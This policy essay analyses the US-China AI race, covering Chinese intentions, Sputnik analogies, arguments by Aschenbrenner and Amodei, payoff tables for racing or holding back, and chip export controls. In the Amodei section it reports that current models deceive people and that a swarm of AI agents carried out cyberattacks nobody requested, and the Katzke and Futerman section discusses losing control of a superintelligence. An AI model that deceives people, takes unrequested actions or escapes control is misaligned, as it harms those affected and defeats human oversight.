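The Chinese government's actions support the same conclusion. It has not centralized the country's computing power. Transformer calls centralization a necessary step for any serious state effort to build AGI the way Silicon Valley imagines, by training ever larger models on ever more chips. Spending is also much lower than in the United States. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, including through its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

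However, low spending may reflect China's limited resources. Export controls restrict its supply of chips, and its companies have less capital. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on more computing power would not make sense for Chinese laboratories. That would be true however much they wanted AGI. Some prominent Chinese scientists also think AGI will need a physical body. If they are right, a Chinese effort to reach AGI might take the form of spending on robots, which an American analyst counting data centers would miss.

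Some statements from China also count against this argument. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology. Gao Wen, a leading computer scientist, wrote in the *People's Daily* that AI was a "strategic commanding height" in competition among major powers. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

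Some of these statements deserve the same suspicion as American ones. DW reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot were trying to go public in the summer of 2026. A company looking for investors has reason to promise AGI. The official statements are harder to discount, but they describe a contest over technology in general, and none sets a goal of reaching superintelligence before the United States.

Anyone who believes China has a crash program for AGI has to assume that it is hiding the evidence, much as believers in the missile gap had to assume that the Soviets were hiding missile tests. That assumption could be correct, because software is easier to hide than missiles, but so far the public evidence is much more consistent with a government that wants useful AI than with one staking everything on AGI.

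### The small gap

The small gap between Chinese and American models is the strongest reason to doubt that China is staying out of the race. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek's own paper on V4 put the model three to six months behind the best systems. It also cites estimates of about seven months and warns that the gap may be widening. American companies were using AI to speed up work on their next models, and two models they announced in April 2026 performed significantly better than earlier ones.

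DeepSeek compared V4 with publicly available models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. If American laboratories had stronger unreleased models, the full gap was larger.

A small gap does not show a country's aims. Following is usually cheaper than leading because a follower can study what worked. A company that only wants customers also has to keep its product close to the best. But the figures do rule out the version of Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument in which Americans could slow down because nobody is close behind. A long American pause would probably let Chinese developers catch up, even if none of them meant to race.

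### Race talk in China

The race narrative is not purely American, since Chinese state media also used it to describe DeepSeek's success rather than treating that success as a business story. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder, 2026) compares how the American government, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, and users of Reddit and its rough Chinese counterpart Zhihu reacted to DeepSeek's R1 model. Xinhua celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead and left the United States following.

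The four groups also disagreed about the significance of the Nvidia chips DeepSeek used to train R1. These were H800s, which Nvidia designed with reduced performance to comply with export controls.

| | Official view of the chip | Public view of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A chokepoint that leaks | A reason to watch Nvidia's share price (Reddit) |
| China | A blockade that failed (Xinhua) | A sign that China still depends on Nvidia's software (Zhihu) |

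Both official views were hard to disprove. American officials took DeepSeek's success with weakened chips as evidence that the controls needed tightening, while Xinhua took it as evidence that controls only push Chinese companies to innovate. Liu and Widder argue that this kind of talk helps create the race it describes, because governments cite the race to justify spending and restrictions, then treat the results as proof that the race is real. R1 had used far less computing power than Americans expected, which might have weakened the case for enormous data centers, but American officials concluded that the country should build them faster.

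The study is evidence against the claim that only Americans tell a race story, but it counts less clearly against Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim about superintelligence. Xinhua was boasting about a good model, and its article appeared in mid-February 2025, nearly three weeks after Andreessen called R1 a Sputnik moment. Some Chinese race talk is plainly a reply to Americans. ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* discusses an essay that sets DeepSeek and socialism against Western capital and ends by discussing OpenAI's lobbying in March 2025. Transformer also reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the Action Plan's opening line had made it harder to argue for safety rules in China. That is only one person's account, but it is direct testimony that American race talk affects the debate there.

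Chinese engineers also have mixed motives. One source told a reporter, in an interview with Columbia Journalism Review, that young people in China's AI industry had been inspired by OpenAI and were not trying to unseat America. But in a September 2026 post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", since other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He was describing a race between companies, and he felt pressure to compete without any national plan for AGI.

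A country can therefore compete hard without naming AGI as its goal. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how China's leaders have used state support for AI since 2017 to narrow the technological gap with the United States. Liu Shaoshan, in *China's AI Gambit*, proposes that China spread its open-source models and technical standards abroad, much as the United States gained influence from the rules that run the internet. This closely resembles Sacks's plan for the American technology stack. The case that China is not racing to AGI is strong, but China is clearly competing in the contest the Trump administration now describes, over whose technology the world adopts.

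## The case for treating AI as a contest, and the replies

If the United States and China are competing over whose technology the world adopts, Americans may have good reasons to treat AI as a contest. Defenders of this view say that alarm produces useful investment, that the leader may gain lasting power, that a lead leaves time for safety work, and that restraint is pointless while a rival carries on. These claims are independent, so someone who expects AI to develop slowly can accept the argument about investment and reject the rest.

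### What alarm achieved after Sputnik

Sputnik frightened Americans into paying for research and education programs that turned out well. The economist Alex Tabarrok lists several in Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*. The budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, tripled in a year and grew more than tenfold over the following decade. In 1958 the government set up NASA and ARPA, the military research agency now called DARPA. The National Defense Education Act created loans for students of engineering and foreign languages. NASA's budget later reached nearly 5 percent of federal spending, and all research and development took well over 10 percent.

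Tabarrok thinks America responded to DeepSeek's R1 with "anxiety and retreat". Trump proposed cutting the NSF by 56 percent and the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, by nearly 40 percent. Foreign scientists were leaving or staying away. Tabarrok sees a bright spot in the private sector, where the big technology companies spend more than $200 billion a year on research, more than the federal government does. He compares R1 with Sputnik to call for ambition, but the comparison also weakens the case for alarm. Presidents treated science in opposite ways after the two similar shocks, so alarm is not enough to guarantee more research funding.

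The gains after 1957 did not depend on the false belief in a missile gap either. The satellite and Yuri Gagarin's flight into orbit in April 1961 were real Soviet firsts. American intelligence agencies abandoned the claim of a missile gap that September, yet NASA's budget kept rising until the mid-1960s. The inflated missile forecasts mainly helped justify more missiles. Americans did not neatly separate their fear of Soviet missiles from their fear of Soviet science, and Congress put the word "defense" in the title of an education law. But a politician who wants money for science can point to a rival's real achievements.

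### The danger of an authoritarian lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for winning the AI race in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected AGI to speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year later. Those systems would accelerate every field of science, including weapons research, and give their owner a decisive strategic advantage. If China built them first, the result might be a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world. He wrote in the chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

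Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reached a similar conclusion that October. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would use AI to gain military superiority. Daily Maverick (2024) found the idea of making the West "stronger and scarier than its enemies" almost convincing. After R1 appeared, Amodei argued that even a tie would be dangerous. In a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), he wrote that if China obtained millions of advanced chips, it could devote more talent and money than the United States to military AI. He thought this, combined with China's industrial base, might give it a commanding lead in everything.

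Amodei held to this view in September 2026, when he called for slower AI development. He agreed with Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had said a few days earlier that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Amodei warned that if China took the lead, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

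Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, thinks Amodei asserts this danger without demonstrating it. In *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the best model while the other had more robots and more factories using AI. A country with a better model would still need minerals, factories, engineers and trained military units to build and use drones. Bauschard also finds Amodei's essay contradictory, because Amodei fears that advanced AI may escape human control but assumes, when he discusses China, that it will obey a government.

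*Against racing to AGI* adds a reason to doubt that a small lead would be decisive. If AI improved in numbered steps, a country at step 30 might easily defeat one at step 15, but not necessarily one at step 29. A large lead would also be hard to keep, because a rival could quickly erase much of it by stealing a finished model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, and stopping the most capable state hackers requires level five.

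These objections work well against Amodei's example of drones but less well against cyberattacks, because software needs no factory and an attacker can copy it at once. Bauschard accepts that a Chinese system able to attack American weapons and infrastructure undetected would be a serious threat. Defenders of competition therefore have a good case for staying close in particular abilities such as cyber defense. Their case for seeking overwhelming superiority is weaker, partly because China might respond to it as they would respond to a Chinese lead. Bauschard notes that China might move against Taiwan.

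### Whether a lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner also thought a lead would make AI safer, because a country that was well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead by spending extra months on alignment when the work became most dangerous. The theoretical model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives this some support, since in the model a leader can be more cautious the further ahead it is.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says developers would use the time gained from a slowdown to study how models fail. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to show the failures that matter. Studying those models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act on their own and deceive people, so researchers can examine those failures directly. Amodei was also alarmed by an incident in which a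 swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

However, the American lead may not be that long. Amodei says democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, or Chinese developers will pass them. A lead of three to seven months would not cover even a one-year slowdown. The remaining time would have to come from tighter export controls or an agreement with China. Amodei supports both, and his plan ends with global coordination.

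Building a lead also uses up time that safety researchers need. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Safety tests also lose much of their value if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge the best reply, that safety research may depend on more capable models, both to study and to do some of the work. If so, it could make sense to hurry now and slow down later, provided that the leader does slow down.

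Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would. They point out that the Trump administration has sought dominance in AI while showing little concern for alignment. Aschenbrenner's plan also required China to stand by while the United States built superintelligence. China would then have to accept American safety rules, or its government would have to be overthrown with tolerable harm. And an American monopoly could help a dictator take power inside the United States.

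Some American developers seem willing to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead. It has also begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. But when one company slows down, its American competitors can overtake it, so Amodei wants legislation covering all of them, including speed limits on using AI to build better AI. Whether the United States would use a national lead to work on safety depends mostly on its government, and Trump has refused to slow down.

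### If only one side holds back

Critics of Amodei's plan think any slowdown would help Beijing. Elliot Leavy says so bluntly in the title of *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026). If China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does, American restraint would only affect which country builds it first.

In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap*, tried to defeat this argument using its own premises. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that states are rational, put their survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing leads to three dangers:

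- **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the leader's data centers before the work is finished. The leader could avoid this if the rival did not understand the danger, but such a rival would not be racing. It could also keep the project secret, but the project would be too big to hide. Or the rival might wait because it expected to win, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for safety.
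- **Loss of control.** AI can give one state a decisive advantage only if it improves very quickly, since rivals would otherwise keep up. Rapid improvement is also when people are most likely to lose control. A system able to defeat the world's armies would then threaten the country that built it.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A race fought to protect democracy could therefore end it.

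Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. The table compares their payoffs with those in *Against racing to AGI*, which takes the usual case for racing and lowers the benefits. Higher numbers are better for the state making the choice.

| Outcome for one state | Katzke and Futerman | *Against racing to AGI*: usual case for racing | *Against racing to AGI*: after objections |
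|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. Even imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence. In the last column, however, racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore need their further claim that restraint makes the rival less likely to race. For instance, if restraint raised the chance of the rival holding back from 20 to 80 percent, it would have an expected value of 2.4, compared with 1.4 for racing.

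Katzke and Futerman's argument that a race to superintelligence is a trap applies only to people who accept its premises. They acknowledge that someone who expects AI to strengthen countries gradually can favor competition without wanting such a race. The treaty they hope for also depends on inspectors being able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI. This looks harder in 2026, when Amodei describes commercial developers across the industry using their models to build the next generation.

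### When racing pays

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational government would still race. The government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, building first is the smaller risk.

The next table extends this example with illustrative numbers. Losing control counts as a loss of 100, whoever built the system, and a rival's victory counts as a loss of 25, 50 or 100. A state that races always finishes first. If it holds back, there is still a 20 percent chance that its rival goes ahead, with the same risk of losing control. The figures are average losses, so lower is better.

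| Chance of losing control | Race | Hold back (rival's victory costs 25) | Hold back (costs 50) | Hold back (costs 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 5.75 | 10.5 | 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 6.5 | 11 | 20 |
| 15% | 15 | 7.25 | 11.5 | 20 |
| 25% | 25 | 8.75 | 12.5 | 20 |

In the second row, for example, a rival's victory counts as a loss of 50. If the rival goes ahead, the average loss is 55, with 10 from losing control and 45 from the rival winning. The rival goes ahead one time in five, so the average loss from holding back is 11. The average loss from racing is 10, which makes racing slightly better.

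At a 5 percent chance of losing control, racing is better in every column, and at 25 percent it is worse in every column. In between, whether racing is better depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. If the rival were certain to go ahead, racing would always be better under these assumptions, because holding back would let the rival win without changing the risk of disaster.

But the assumptions favor racing. Suppose racing provokes the rival to try harder, and the rival then wins one race in four. In the example above, the loss from racing rises from 10 to 21.25, and holding back becomes a much better choice. Haste or a risk of war would raise the loss further.

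Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, makes a related point without numbers in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026). People may be racing even though speed does not serve their interests, just as chess champions may play chess at an event that gives prizes only for checkers. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A city cannot learn what is inside by watching other cities hurry. Grace leaves open what the horses hold, a question that corresponds to the chance of losing control in the table. Her argument shows that a rival's speed is not enough to justify racing, though it does not rule out other reasons to race.

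### Where the camps overlap

Many people on each side accept part of the other's case. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the race to superintelligence a fiction, agrees that American competitiveness in AI matters. Bauschard thinks the United States should keep pace with China. Amodei wants to stay ahead of China but also to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to his plan, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of AI development.

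Bessent has also argued for both competition and cooperation. Less than two weeks after saying that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, he proposed the AI incident channel that Trump and Xi later agreed to open (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). In November he said he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Others who want to beat China reject safety rules. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire accused Anthropic of exploiting real geopolitical risks to justify regulation that would protect its market position.

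Defenders of competition disagree most sharply over chips. Anthropic argues that computing power is the democracies' main advantage and that export controls protect it. The United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China as early as 2019 and of AI chips in 2022, then tightened the rules in each of the next three years, according to CNAS (2025). Smuggling has weakened these controls. According to Phenomenal World, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China access to the best American AI hardware when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI strategy in March 2025. Within months, Nvidia had persuaded Trump to allow some sales.

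The two policies rest on different ideas of what winning means. Withholding chips makes most sense if a few months' lead could bring lasting dominance, because every chip that reaches a Chinese laboratory might shorten that lead. Selling them makes more sense if AI spreads gradually and the winner is the country whose products others depend on. Even then, Chinese customers can use the chips that keep them dependent on Nvidia to train Chinese models.
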